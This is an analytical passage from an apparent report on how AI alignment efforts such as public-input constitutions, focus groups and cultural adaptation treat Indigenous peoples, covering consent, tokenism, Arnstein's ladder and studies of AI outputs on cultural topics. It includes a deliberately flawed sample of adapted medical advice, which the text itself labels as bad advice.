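Huang and colleagues chose the multiplied score partly to guard against a tyranny of the majority, but it would not help here. If the 30 are spread evenly over the two opinion groups, the score is 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.94. If all of them are in the smaller group of 350, the score is still 0.91. Both scores are far above the cut-off. The statement would fail only if the software treated the 30 as a third group, because agreement in that group would be close to zero, and so would the product. The formula thus lets a very small group veto a statement, but the software forms groups from people's votes on all the statements.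 Thirty people who differ from everyone else on ceremonies but agree with them about politeness and accuracy will not be placed in a group of their own.

The organisers could solve the statistical problem by recruiting more Native participants, since a sample of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error to about 3 points. The result would still be an opinion poll that averages over hundreds of nations with different rules.

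### Focus groups and global dialogues

Researchers at Google DeepMind used a method that gives small groups more attention. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023 with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts on hateful speech first listed typical insults and stereotypes about each group. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations on these themes and picked out ambiguous ones. Participants rated each chatbot reply for appropriateness, discussed it with a moderator, and rated it again. Two researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, which outside experts checked against what the participants had said.

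Participants raised points in discussion that would not have come up in a vote on short statements. In one conversation, a chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to their poorer access to computers. A participant called this partly correct, but said it left out that states do not give Black schools the same services. The researchers coded about a fifth of the participants' rules as dealing with impartiality, but none of the rules in Claude's constitution at the time. They coded none of the participants' rules as dealing with respect for human rights, but several of Claude's. People who discuss sample replies naturally produce rules about replies, and are less likely to question where the model got its knowledge.

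STELA had no Indigenous group. A Native woman could have joined one of the women's groups, but as a woman rather than as a Native person. Bergman and colleagues chose the four groups because they had been historically marginalised and were feasible to recruit, and presented the study as a first round that others could extend.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since worked on a much larger scale, holding six Global Dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries, according to *Democracy and AI*, its review of that year. Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings. The organisation publishes the responses as an open dataset (Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*). It also ran a deliberation on political bias with about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and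 conservatives, who produced 107 criteria for judging a model's answers.

The review reports differences by region, culture and lived experience but does not mention Indigenous peoples. The UN usually estimates that they make up about 6 percent of the world's population. If 10,000 participants matched that population, about 600 would be Indigenous. There are around 5,000 Indigenous peoples, so most would again have no participant, and the 600 would take part as residents of countries such as Brazil or India. Individual opinions also cannot replace a people's institutions. In the dialogues, 58 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. If a tribe's citizens gave the same answer, their council would have reason to worry but would keep its authority.

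Two of the organisation's other projects may matter more to Indigenous peoples. One is Weval, which lets people without technical training write tests for AI models. Civil society groups in Sri Lanka used it before the 2025 local elections and found that most models gave generic answers to practical questions about voting, often even when the question included local details. A tribe could use it to test whether models misrepresent its government or retell restricted stories. The tribe would have to keep some questions private, as Te Hiku does with its speech benchmark, because publishing a list of restricted stories would itself break the protocol that restricts them.

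The other project tests "digital twins", AI models that stand in for members of a group and predict their views. The organisation wants to measure how accurate the twins are before anyone relies on them. For Indigenous peoples, greater accuracy increases the danger, because a developer whose model predicted Diné survey answers perfectly might be tempted to stop asking the Diné. But a council has not agreed to something just because a model predicts that it would.

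Organisers are now trying to bring public deliberation into international AI policy. Participants at a March 2026 meeting discussed a "citizens track" and early contributions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI (Connected by Data, *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central*, 2026). Others want a separate place for Indigenous peoples. Park (2026), in *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, calls for a governance framework that puts them at the centre of the AI ecosystem. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* describes a panel that presented Native Nations' priorities for AI to investors, who can press developers that ignore a vote.

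### Why a sample cannot consent for a people

Carroll and colleagues distinguish stakeholders from rights-holders, who have the power to refuse. A citizens track would leave out that power. Collective Constitutional AI, STELA and the Global Dialogues treat any Indigenous participants as individual stakeholders. The developer weighs their views with everyone else's and decides what to do with the result.

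Free, prior and informed consent has to come from a people's own institutions, so a poll cannot supply it. Respondents speak only for themselves, are not bound by their answers, and cannot negotiate terms as a government does before signing a treaty. STELA's participants were anonymous and went by two letters of their choice, which protected their privacy but would prevent a people from holding them to account as its representatives.

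In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a "right to AI" that belongs to communities as well as individuals. They argue that consulting communities is not enough unless communities can also shape a system's aims and limits. They adapt Arnstein's ladder, a scale of public participation, into four tiers. In the second-lowest tier, a company takes in some public feedback but keeps control of the training data and the model's behaviour, which fairly describes Collective Constitutional AI. The proposed right would extend to any affected community, including a neighbourhood or a group of patients. The Indigenous claim covers only peoples with a right to govern themselves, but it is stronger because it includes the power to refuse.

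A people's consent is needed for rules in an AI constitution that concern its own knowledge, language or representation, such as whether a model should retell that people's ceremonial stories or imitate its elders. No people has special authority over general rules, such as whether a chatbot should be concise. On those, Indigenous people have the same claim as anyone else to a fair chance of being heard, which better sampling can provide. The UN Expert Mechanism's view that a people's say should grow with the effect on its rights offers a sensible way to draw the line between the two kinds of rule.

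The most common objection to requiring consent is that it is unworkable. There are thousands of peoples, and a developer may release several models a year, so no model would ever be released if every people had to approve every release. Limiting consent to matters that concern a particular people makes the task smaller, and a developer can reduce it further with cautious defaults. For example, it could tell its models not to retell material known to be restricted, and relax the rule for any people that asks. Peoples can also authorise a shared body to negotiate standard terms. Some work and expense would remain, and developers should bear it. That burden is a reason to seek consent on fewer matters, but not to treat a survey as consent.

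Another objection is that peoples disagree internally. A council may ignore young people, women or citizens in distant cities, all of whom a random sample can reach. This is the best argument for surveys, but a tribe can also run its own. It could use Polis among its citizens to see where families or generations differ, then let its council decide after seeing the results. The votes would then be advice to the tribe's government, rather than what an outside company takes to be the tribe's answer. If the council ignored the advice, citizens could vote it out or challenge it through their own procedures, which they cannot do with a company.

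The hardest objection to answer is about equal votes. Huang and colleagues regard their method as a step towards a fair process because every participant has an equal ability to speak and vote. If tribes get a separate say, a Navajo citizen seems to count twice, once as a member of the public and once through her nation. The reply is that the two decisions are about different things. A homeowner votes in city elections and also decides who may enter her house, and her neighbours do not think this gives her two votes. The reply works as long as a people decides only about its own knowledge and affairs. It would fail if a people claimed a veto over what a chatbot tells everyone about a topic such as abortion.

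Critics may still ask why Indigenous peoples should have this authority when Catholics or Deaf people, who also have norms and communities, do not. The answer depends on self-determination, because Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the present states existed and most never agreed to give that up. Someone who thinks this history creates no political rights today will reject that answer, however well the deliberation is designed. Even they could accept that a clan which has kept a song private has some say over whether a company may distribute it.

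### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers have also tried to make models less one-sided. In a 2024 paper, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pluralism in alignment, the work of making AI act on human values. An Overton pluralist model gives the range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

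If a user asks where the Havasupai came from, an Overton pluralist model would give both the geneticists' account of ancient migration and the Havasupai account of their origin. A steerable model would give the Havasupai account alone if the user asked for it. If a thousand users asked a distributional model matched to the US population, it would probably never give the Havasupai account, because fewer than a thousand of the more than 330 million people in the US are Havasupai. Distributional pluralism is therefore the worst of the three for small peoples, unless the model is matched to the people itself.

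Overton pluralism treats each tradition as a perspective to include, which conflicts with some cultural protocols that require silence. A model that tries to be fair to every tradition may add a restricted story to its answer to represent the people it belongs to. A steerable model will do the same for anyone who asks it to speak as an elder. All three kinds of pluralism leave open who decides which accounts are reasonable and what counts as the Havasupai perspective.

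In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want communities to be able to customise AI systems and decide for themselves what the systems should aim at, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. A tribal government could be one such centre. But "community" can also mean any group of users with shared tastes, and under that definition the Navajo Nation would have the same standing as any other group.

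### Ontological flattening

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that collecting more preferences can still impose a single view of what exists. An AI system has an ontology, a set of working assumptions about what exists, how things relate and what counts as evidence. "Ontological flattening" happens when designers turn a contested or local meaning into a fixed technical category and treat that category as neutral. Mushkani sets four conditions for it: the original idea must be contested or depend on its context; the system must fix it in a narrow category or measure; disagreement or context must disappear or be treated as noise; and the people affected must lack any real means of changing the category.

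Flattening differs from bias. A model is biased if it puts things in the wrong categories, for example by rating Native applicants as less reliable than they are. Flattening is a fault in the categories themselves, so a model can apply them accurately and still flatten. For example, a survey might include a question about whether an AI should put people's interests before those of rivers. Many Māori regard a river as an ancestor, so for them the question is about choosing between a relative and the rest of the family. Researchers could record their answers without error and still miss what they think.

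Mushkani's own examples come from city planning. In one, thirty community organisations worked for two years on images of good public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The team then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority votes to train an image generator. People preferred its pictures to the original model's more often than the reverse, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that the images were equally good, that a picture cannot show whether a square is safe, or that people disagreed, and asking people to choose the better image does not reveal which. Such cases show how flattening can happen, but they give no evidence of how often it happens to Indigenous peoples.

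The idea fits Collective Constitutional AI in several respects. A participant who thought her elders should answer a question could only press "pass". The scoring formula counts only agreement, so a pass lowers a statement's score just as a "disagree" does. The idea also fits the principle about respect, since one person may think respect means answering politely and in full, while another thinks it means leaving a sacred story alone. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who have to interpret general rules in cases nobody foresaw. In this exercise the grader model had the judge's role, and it had learned what "respectful" means mostly from text by non-Indigenous people.

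Defenders can reply that every procedure has to fix some categories, including a tribal council's. Mushkani accepts this, and considers simplifying legitimate if the system has a limited scope, its designers document their reasons and keep a record of dissent, and the people affected can appeal. Collective Constitutional AI was well documented, since the team published its data and listed its judgement calls, but participants had no way to appeal the categories afterwards. Mushkani calls the missing element "procedural pluralism", which gives the people affected a say over the categories as well as the answers.

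### The Indigenous Protocol and AI workshops

A group of mostly Indigenous researchers and artists had already tried to discuss AI starting from their own categories. They met at two workshops in Honolulu between March and June 2019, with support from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. The participants came from communities in Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific, and included engineers, historians, linguists, artists and language teachers. Jason Edward Lewis, one of the organisers, edited the resulting *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020).

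The workshops began with the question of what relationship Indigenous people should have with AI, which was not put to voters on Polis. In an earlier essay, *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis and three co-authors had considered whether AI could have a place among a community's relations. The constitution from the 2023 exercise, by contrast, includes the principle that AI should be used as a tool. Participants in Honolulu talked, wrote and built things over about twenty months, during and between the meetings. The position paper contains essays, poetry, artworks and designs, including a design for Hua Kiʻi, a prototype app that recognises an object in a photograph and gives its Hawaiian name. Suzanne Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist, used the steps for building a sweat lodge as a model for building a computer ethically, from mining its metals to disposing of it.

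The group chose not to present a single Indigenous perspective on AI. It reasoned that none exists, because Indigenous knowledge grows out of particular territories and their histories. A list of agreed values would have obscured the differences between, say, Hawaiian and Lakota protocols, though a company could have used it more easily. The paper does offer seven guidelines as a starting point.

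| Guideline | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Locality | Design AI in partnership with a specific community, so that it serves that community and also connects to wider concerns |
| Relationality and reciprocity | Take account of how humans and non-humans depend on one another, and let each community decide where AI belongs among them |
| Responsibility, relevance and accountability | Make systems built with or for a community answer to that community first |
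| Governance from Indigenous protocols | Base the rules for AI on existing protocols, and develop new ones where needed |
| The cultural nature of computing | Recognise that every technology expresses the culture of its makers |
| Ethical design of the extended stack | Judge the whole system, including the mining, energy and waste behind it |
| Data sovereignty | Let communities control how others collect, analyse and use their data |

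Collective Constitutional AI looked in 2023 for rules that most Americans would accept for one model. Under the first guideline, locality, a system made with the Hawaiian community may instead follow different rules from one made with the Lakota. The workshop participants also had about twenty months for what Polis users did in a short online session, and could change the questions.

Like the Polis voters, however, they did not represent a people, since no nation had sent them with a mandate. The paper warns that its guidelines do not replace a relationship with a particular community. A developer that follows all seven still has to ask Hawaiians about Hawaiian stories. The guidelines are also too general to train on. A grader model could not reliably judge which of two answers shows more reciprocity, and would probably pick the one that sounds warmer.

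More recent research tries to close this gap. Eco-Business' *AI should draw on Indigenous values to tackle environmental challenges* reports a study with a framework for bringing Indigenous knowledge and values into AI governance. The study examines how to turn such ethical principles into practical requirements for individual AI projects. For a hypothetical model that detects illegal logging in satellite images, the principles could become requirements that an inspector can check. "Data sovereignty" could mean that the forest's people must agree in writing before the developer collects images, and that their council can have sacred sites removed from the map. "Accountability" could mean that the council receives each alert before the police do.

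This approach suits individual projects because each is tied to a place, which usually shows whose consent it needs. A general-purpose chatbot isn't tied to a place, so its developer would have to work topic by topic. The developer might agree with the Passamaquoddy on how the model handles their songs, while the wider public decides how it gives advice on tax returns.

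## When cultural adaptation is tokenistic

Cultural adaptation is tokenistic when it uses a culture's visible signs without giving its people a say or changing anything that matters to them. For example, a developer might have a model greet Māori users with "Kia ora" and add a carved pattern to the screen, but leave everything else as it was. This saves the time and money needed to reach an agreement with Māori about how the model handles their culture. The lack of a say and the lack of meaningful change are separate failures, and either can occur without the other.

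Suppose a New Zealand bank runs a home-loan chatbot. Much Māori land has many owners, so a family that wants to build on it cannot simply offer it as security, and the usual mortgage advice is of little use to them. If the bank only adds "Kia ora" to that advice, the adaptation fails in both ways, because the family cannot use the advice and Māori have had no say in it. If bank staff study Māori land law and rewrite the advice without asking any Māori, the family gets something useful, but Māori still have had no say. If an iwi negotiates with the bank and obtains only a greeting in its own dialect, the family still cannot use the advice, even though the iwi has had a say.

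### Arnstein's ladder of participation

Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks the ways officials involve citizens by how much power the citizens gain. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and took most of her examples from such programmes. The last column below applies her eight rungs, from lowest to highest, to a chatbot that a developer adapts for a tribe.

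| Arnstein's group | Rung | What happens | A chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonparticipation | Manipulation | Officials put people on powerless committees to win their support | The developer invites elders to a launch and publishes the photographs |
| Nonparticipation | Therapy | Officials treat people's complaints as a fault in the people | Members who object to the chatbot get a course on using AI |
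| Tokenism | Informing | Officials give information and leave no room for a reply | The developer tells the tribe the release date |
| Tokenism | Consultation | Officials ask for opinions but promise nothing | The developer surveys members about sample answers |
| Tokenism | Placation | People advise, and officials decide | A member sits on a board that the developer can overrule |
| Citizen power | Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | The developer and the tribal council must both approve the adaptation |
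| Citizen power | Delegated power | People have the main authority over a programme | The council writes the chatbot's instructions about the tribe |
| Citizen power | Citizen control | People run the programme themselves | The tribe runs its own chatbot |

Arnstein explains why asking for opinions is not enough. In New Haven, officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and presented the meeting as participation in planning. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. In many surveys, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds, but Arnstein suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known free health insurance was possible. Public consultations on AI values carry the same risk when participants don't know what else they could ask for.

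Consultation can still change a programme. Local shopkeepers in Denver were overcharging residents, and planners assumed the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The programme improved because these planners happened to listen, but the residents gained no power.

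Arnstein calls the ladder a simplification and notes that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group. She also warns that, at any rung, officials may hire people from a neighbourhood either to use their skills or to buy off their opposition. Employing a Māori person at an AI company therefore does not prove that Māori have a say. The ladder is also limited for Indigenous peoples because delegated power is granted by someone else, and in Model Cities the city council kept a final veto. A people that claims data sovereignty claims an authority it already has, so an adaptation could reach a high rung and still fall short of that claim.

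### Surface structure and deep structure

*Cultural sensitivity in public health* (Resnicow and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes between surface and deep structure in health campaigns, which helps describe adaptation that lacks substance. Surface structure means matching a campaign's materials to the audience's observable characteristics, using familiar people, places, language, music, food and clothing. Deep structure means addressing the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that influence the behaviour the campaign targets. Surface changes generally make people more receptive to a message, while deep changes make it relevant to their lives.

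*Smart Walk*, a phone-based exercise programme for African American women, was adapted at both the surface and deeper levels. The surface changes included pictures of African American women exercising and a presenter from the local community. The deeper changes dealt with hair care, ideas about body shape and the duty to look after others. If a woman avoids exercise because sweat ruins her hairstyle, more pictures of women who look like her won't address that.

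The evidence that deep changes work better than surface ones is mixed. *Cultural Adaptations of Healthcare Interventions* cites a synthesis of mental health programmes for young people in which surface changes alone produced results similar to those of control groups. But *Effectiveness of Cultural Adaptations of Interventions Aimed at Smoking Cessation*, a review that also covers diet and exercise programmes for ethnic minorities, found no sign that the level of adaptation mattered. Of the studies that included deep changes, four had statistically significant effects and nine did not.

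The distinction is also hard to apply. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts*, a review of guidance for people who adapt health programmes, calls it "rather theoretical" and found no guidance paper with a method for using it. Translation, for example, counts as a surface change, yet people who can't read the original can't use it without a translation.

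### Thick and thin outputs

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) make a related complaint about language models in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*. Developers collect facts and survey answers about a country, such as "Singaporeans value being on time", and count a model as culturally aligned if its answers match them. They seldom say first what a culturally aligned answer should achieve, so patterns the model learned from uneven data end up defining that goal.

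Orlowski and his colleagues borrow their remedy from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who compared a twitch with a wink. The eyelid moves the same way in both, but only the wink is meant to communicate. A thin description records the movement, and a thick description explains what it meant to the people present. A thick output likewise reflects the cultural meaning of a situation. If a man asks a chatbot to help him write a speech for a funeral on a marae, a thin output would be a standard eulogy with Māori greetings added. A thick one would take account of his relationship to the dead and to the hosts, which affects what he should say and whether he should be the one to speak.

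Orlowski and colleagues set three conditions for cultural alignment, all of them necessary:

1. The model has an adequate representation of a particular cultural context, limited to what the product is for.
2. The model can produce thick outputs.
3. The output responds to the context and intent that the user has expressed or implied.

Because of the third condition, the paper argues that only an individual exchange can be culturally aligned, not a model as a whole. A score of 90 percent on a test of cultural questions would therefore not establish alignment. The paper recommends feedback from users of different cultures and ethnographic study of real conversations. It includes no experiment, so it leaves open whether thick outputs serve people better.

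A company could also meet all three conditions by studying a people closely without their agreement. For restricted knowledge, a thick output is worse than a thin one. A chatbot that explains a ceremony's inner meaning to anyone who asks may break a protocol that one that only used a few stock phrases would not.

### AI stories in five African communities

In two studies from 2026, people judged AI output about their own culture. Neither study concerns Indigenous peoples in the UN's sense, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

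In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) worked with 19 people from five communities: Hausa in Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. Seven AI models wrote 199 short illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. The participants scored stories about their own community from 0 to 100 and marked the words and parts of images that influenced their scores. They then discussed their reasons in 15 focus groups of about two hours each.

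Participants marked 86 percent of the selected passages of text as fitting their culture, but only 74 percent of the selected parts of images. From the discussions, the researchers identified eight ways a story can go wrong. The closest to tokenism is forced insertion, as when a Kikuyu name felt "thrown in" to a story whose other details came from elsewhere. In substitution, a detail from another people replaces the right one. Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa participants all came across *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food. In hallucination, the model invents a practice or a meaning, as when one story described *umxhentso*, an AmaXhosa dance, as a dish. Stories also broke cultural norms. One showed a man wearing a hat in a hospital consultation, which a Xichangana participant considered disrespectful. Others used the wrong variety of a language, paired text with images that contradicted it, or relied on stereotypes.

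The remaining fault is omission, which can occur in a story with no errors. An AmaXhosa participant described one story as something "anybody from any culture could narrate". A developer who removed every wrong detail from a story could be left with one like this.

Ochieng and colleagues also had five AI models score the stories on the same scale, to see whether AI judges could replace people. They measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.82 to 0.89 for Luo stories and 0.67 to 0.80 for Hausa. For AmaXhosa they were 0.26 to 0.40, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Correlation also doesn't show whether a model's scores are consistently too high or too low. Xichangana participants gave their stories an average of 24.5, while the AI models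 scored them 35 to 45 points higher. Two of the models scored Kikuyu stories 14 to 16 points lower than participants did.

A developer that relied on these AI judges would have released the Xichangana stories believing them acceptable. The human scores also have weaknesses, since each community had only a few participants and the Xichangana participants often disagreed on exact scores. But they agreed that the stories were poor, which the AI judges' scores did not show.

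### Rubrics for images of cultural objects

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, involved people earlier, in helping to set the standard. They held hour-long workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in Britain, 9 people from the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from neighbouring Kerala. Participants discussed real and AI-generated pictures of two objects per community and said what made a picture acceptable. The researchers turned their answers into rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. A picture must meet every one.

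The participants contributed preferences as well as facts. A braille notetaker, a device for writing and reading notes by touch, can have an ordinary keyboard or a braille one. Blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille keyboard, partly because such pictures support their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. When the researchers asked the AI model GPT-4o for a rubric, the rubric required a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

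The researchers then generated 50 pictures of each object with five image models. For each object, one member of the team applied the rubric by hand, and GPT-4o applied it as an automated judge. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the agreement a judge would have reached by rejecting every picture.

| Object | Acceptable to the human | Acceptable to GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if the judge rejected everything |
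|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human around 80 percent of the time, but a judge that always says no would have done at least as well on everything except the guide cane. GPT-4o approved about a sixth of the boat pictures, all of which the human had rejected. GPT-4o and the image models are now old, and current ones may do better. It is still worth comparing any automated judge with one that always says no, because a high rate of agreement means little when nearly every picture is bad.

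Johnson and colleagues call their method "consultation" and cite Arnstein. The participants shaped the criteria but did not own the rubrics or control their use. The researchers also left out criteria that participants disagreed on, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape, and acknowledge that this can favour a group's dominant view.

### A therapy chatbot based on Ubuntu

In *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt a chatbot in depth for South Africans in general, so this case isn't about an Indigenous people in the UN's sense either. The framework combines cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question unhelpful thoughts and take up rewarding activities, with Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person's well-being depends on ties to others. Ubuntu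 is often expressed as "I am because we are".

The surface changes include a local name for the chatbot (Karabo), a greeting in the user's language, respectful titles, simple English and familiar metaphors. The researchers also count replacing clinical words as a surface change. Karabo avoids "depression" because the term carries stigma, and uses everyday words such as "tired" instead. But this can change more than the style, since a user who hears only that he is tired may not learn that he could have a treatable illness.

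The deeper changes affect the therapy itself. In standard therapy, the suggested activity might be exercise or a hobby, whereas in the Ubuntu version it is prayer or joining in community life. The user still considers what evidence supports a thought, as in standard therapy, but also how his family might see the matter and how his actions affect them.

To teach the model this approach, the researchers had an OpenAI model rewrite 5,711 exchanges from artificial counselling sessions. It added Ubuntu ideas, Bible verses and proverbs, which a program drew at random from a list of 100 until the rewriting model judged one suitable or reached a retry limit. The paper defines Ubuntu by connectedness, competency and consciousness, but its account of the rewriting instead lists control, commitment and challenge, so it is unclear which values went into the training data. The researchers acknowledge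 that the rewriting model had learned about Ubuntu from mostly Western text.

Three psychologists rated samples of the result. The Ubuntu changes averaged 3.82 out of 5, the proverbs 3.86 and the scripture 2.36. One psychologist commented that they would generally keep religion out of psychological practice. Forane and colleagues attribute the scripture's low score to Western professional norms and conclude that it confirms the need for cultural adaptation. This is unconvincing because two of the psychologists have a background in African psychology, and because ratings can't test an idea if high and low scores both count as support for it.

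The deeper changes may also have had little effect on the chatbot's answers. In one test conversation, a user who supports a whole family writes that praying no longer helps and that God doesn't seem to hear. Karabo suggests talking to someone the user trusts but doesn't address the remark about prayer. Later it recommends balancing care for the family with self-care, which any standard chatbot might have advised. The project aimed for substantive adaptation and partly achieved it, but no prospective users took part in the design or the tests.

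### Māori names in the AI industry

In a 2025 presentation, Taiuru counted at least seven non-Māori AI companies in New Zealand that use the Māori language in their branding, at least one of them incorrectly. He also lists attempts to register trade marks such as "AI Aotearoa" and "AI-WAKA", both since abandoned, and 15 ".ai" web addresses that use Māori words, including *iwi*, *marae* and *taonga*. He describes these addresses as cybersquatted, which usually means someone registered them to profit from a name that others have a better claim to.

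A Māori name suggests a connection with Māori that the company may not have. But the count alone doesn't prove tokenism, because it doesn't show which companies consulted Māori or whether their products serve Māori well. Taiuru lists the trade marks and web addresses under "Cultural Appropriation/Appreciation", a heading that allows for either.

Among data centres with Māori names, he mentions Mātai, which belongs to the GCSB, New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency. Ngāti Whātua o Kaipara, the people with authority over the area, named the building after Rangi Mātai, an ancestral fortified village with a view in every direction. The agency did not take the name without their consent, but naming the building does not in itself give them a say over what the agency stores there or whom it watches.

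Companies can also offer more than a name, such as a data framework co-designed with Māori communities. Taiuru lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the telecommunications company Spark among the organisations that have one. Such a framework can change how a company handles Māori data, if the company follows it.

### Trust and stereotypes

A reasonable defence of surface adaptation is that people can't benefit from a product they never open. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* reports that viewers responded well to health videos whose makers had changed little more than the food, climate and communities on screen. Forane and colleagues likewise argue that where stigma keeps people from seeking help, the first task is to get them to engage. A respectful title such as "Baba" or "Mma" for an older user takes almost no effort to add and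 may help.

But trust is valuable only if the product deserves it. If "Kia ora" makes a Māori family more willing to follow the bank's unsuitable advice, the greeting has made them worse off. The defence therefore works for products that already serve the people well and only need to reach them.

Deep adaptation has the opposite danger. It requires a theory of what a people values, which the developer may then apply to every member. Forane and colleagues reasoned that most South Africans are Christian and had Karabo assume that the user is too, which is wrong for its Muslim users. Asking how the family sees things may help one user but harm another whose family beats her. Wrong assumptions about a user's values can lead to bad advice, whereas an unsuitable greeting is only a small annoyance.

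The review of programmes on smoking, diet and exercise suggests that such theories are often wrong. Three of the four programmes that drew on family values or involved relatives had significant effects, but none of the five that drew on religious values did. These numbers are too small to prove that religion never helps, but they suggest that developers should test a supposed core value before building a product around it.

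Giving people control offers some protection against tokenism, because they know their culture is varied and still changing. In the workshops described in *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026), participants trained image models on pictures they had chosen. Ordinary models tended to produce generic royal courts when asked for Mughal miniatures, a historical style of Indian painting. With the models they had trained, participants made miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. They still depended on commercial models whose training data they could not inspect.

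Hibbeler and Kulis describe an Indigenous example from Arizona, the parenting programme Parenting in 2 Worlds. Three urban American Indian communities took part in the research to adapt it, which aimed to change the programme's deep structure while staying faithful to the original. According to *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma*, no agreed guidelines exist for adapting mental health treatment to ethnic groups in general, let alone trauma treatment to Indigenous peoples.

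### Questions to ask about a product

1. Who could have stopped the adaptation? If the people's representatives could only advise, it belongs among Arnstein's rungs of tokenism, however many meetings they attended.
2. What exactly did they agree to? Permission to use a name or a greeting does not cover the use of stories or recordings.
3. What is left without the greeting, the name and the pictures? A reader can put the same practical question to the adapted and the ordinary version and compare the advice.
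4. Did the people themselves identify the problem that the adaptation solves? The planners in Denver had a sincere theory about what residents needed, and it was wrong.
5. Who checked the answers? If an AI model did, the developer should be able to show that its scores match those of members of this particular people.
6. Can a user correct the product's assumptions about her? A Māori user may want advice on jointly owned land, or she may just want an ordinary mortgage on a flat in Wellington.
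7. Can the people change or withdraw the adaptation later, and what would the company then have to remove?

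## How adapting an answer can change its content

Many differences between an adapted answer and the ordinary one are harmless. Adding a Māori greeting to medical advice does not change the advice, but omitting a warning may put the reader at risk. Other changes are harder to judge, such as reordering the same sentences.

### The layers of an answer

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot, "My doctor has prescribed metformin for type 2 diabetes. What should I know before I start?" The table compares an ordinary answer with one adapted for a user who has said she is Māori. The adapted answer is written to differ at every layer, and parts of it are bad advice.

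| Layer | Ordinary answer | Adapted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language and tone | "Take it with food, because it can upset your stomach." | "Kia ora. Take it with kai, because it can upset your stomach." |
| Examples | Toast at breakfast | The shared meal at a hui (gathering) |
| Order and emphasis | Begins with the medicine and ends with diet | Begins with family meals and reaches the medicine in the last line |
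| Omissions | Warns that long-term use can lower vitamin B12 | Has no such warning |
| Recommendations | Book a blood test in three months | Bring a relative to the next appointment |
| Factual claims | The medicine reduces the sugar that the liver releases | A herbal tea lowers blood sugar just as well |
| Value judgements | "Whether you take it is up to you." | "Your health matters to your whole family, so decide together." |

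A practical test is whether two users who relied on these answers would end up believing or doing different things about their diabetes. A change of language or tone usually makes no such difference. Sometimes the tone has to change for the content to stay the same. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, point out that a Polish speaker can offer help with an imperative, while an English speaker would ask a question because the imperative would sound rude. Similarly, in medical advice, one reader will take "You might like to book a blood test" as a polite instruction and another will take it as optional.

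Examples normally belong to manner too, but this one changes the content. People eat breakfast every day but may attend a hui only once a month, so a user who followed the example literally would miss most of her doses. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) reports that AI models adapting maths problems to other cultures sometimes replace an item with a different kind of thing. That rarely matters in a sum about sharing sweets, but replacing lentils with white rice in advice on diabetes changes the advice.

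Adaptations that alter an answer's order or emphasis, or go further, usually change its content. A user who stops reading halfway through the adapted answer learns about family meals and nothing about her medicine, even if every sentence is true. According to *Not What, But How* (2026), tests of cultural knowledge check answers against a single correct one and ignore the framing, so they tend to miss this problem. Omissions are even harder for the user to notice, since she would have to know about vitamin B12 already to see that the warning is missing.

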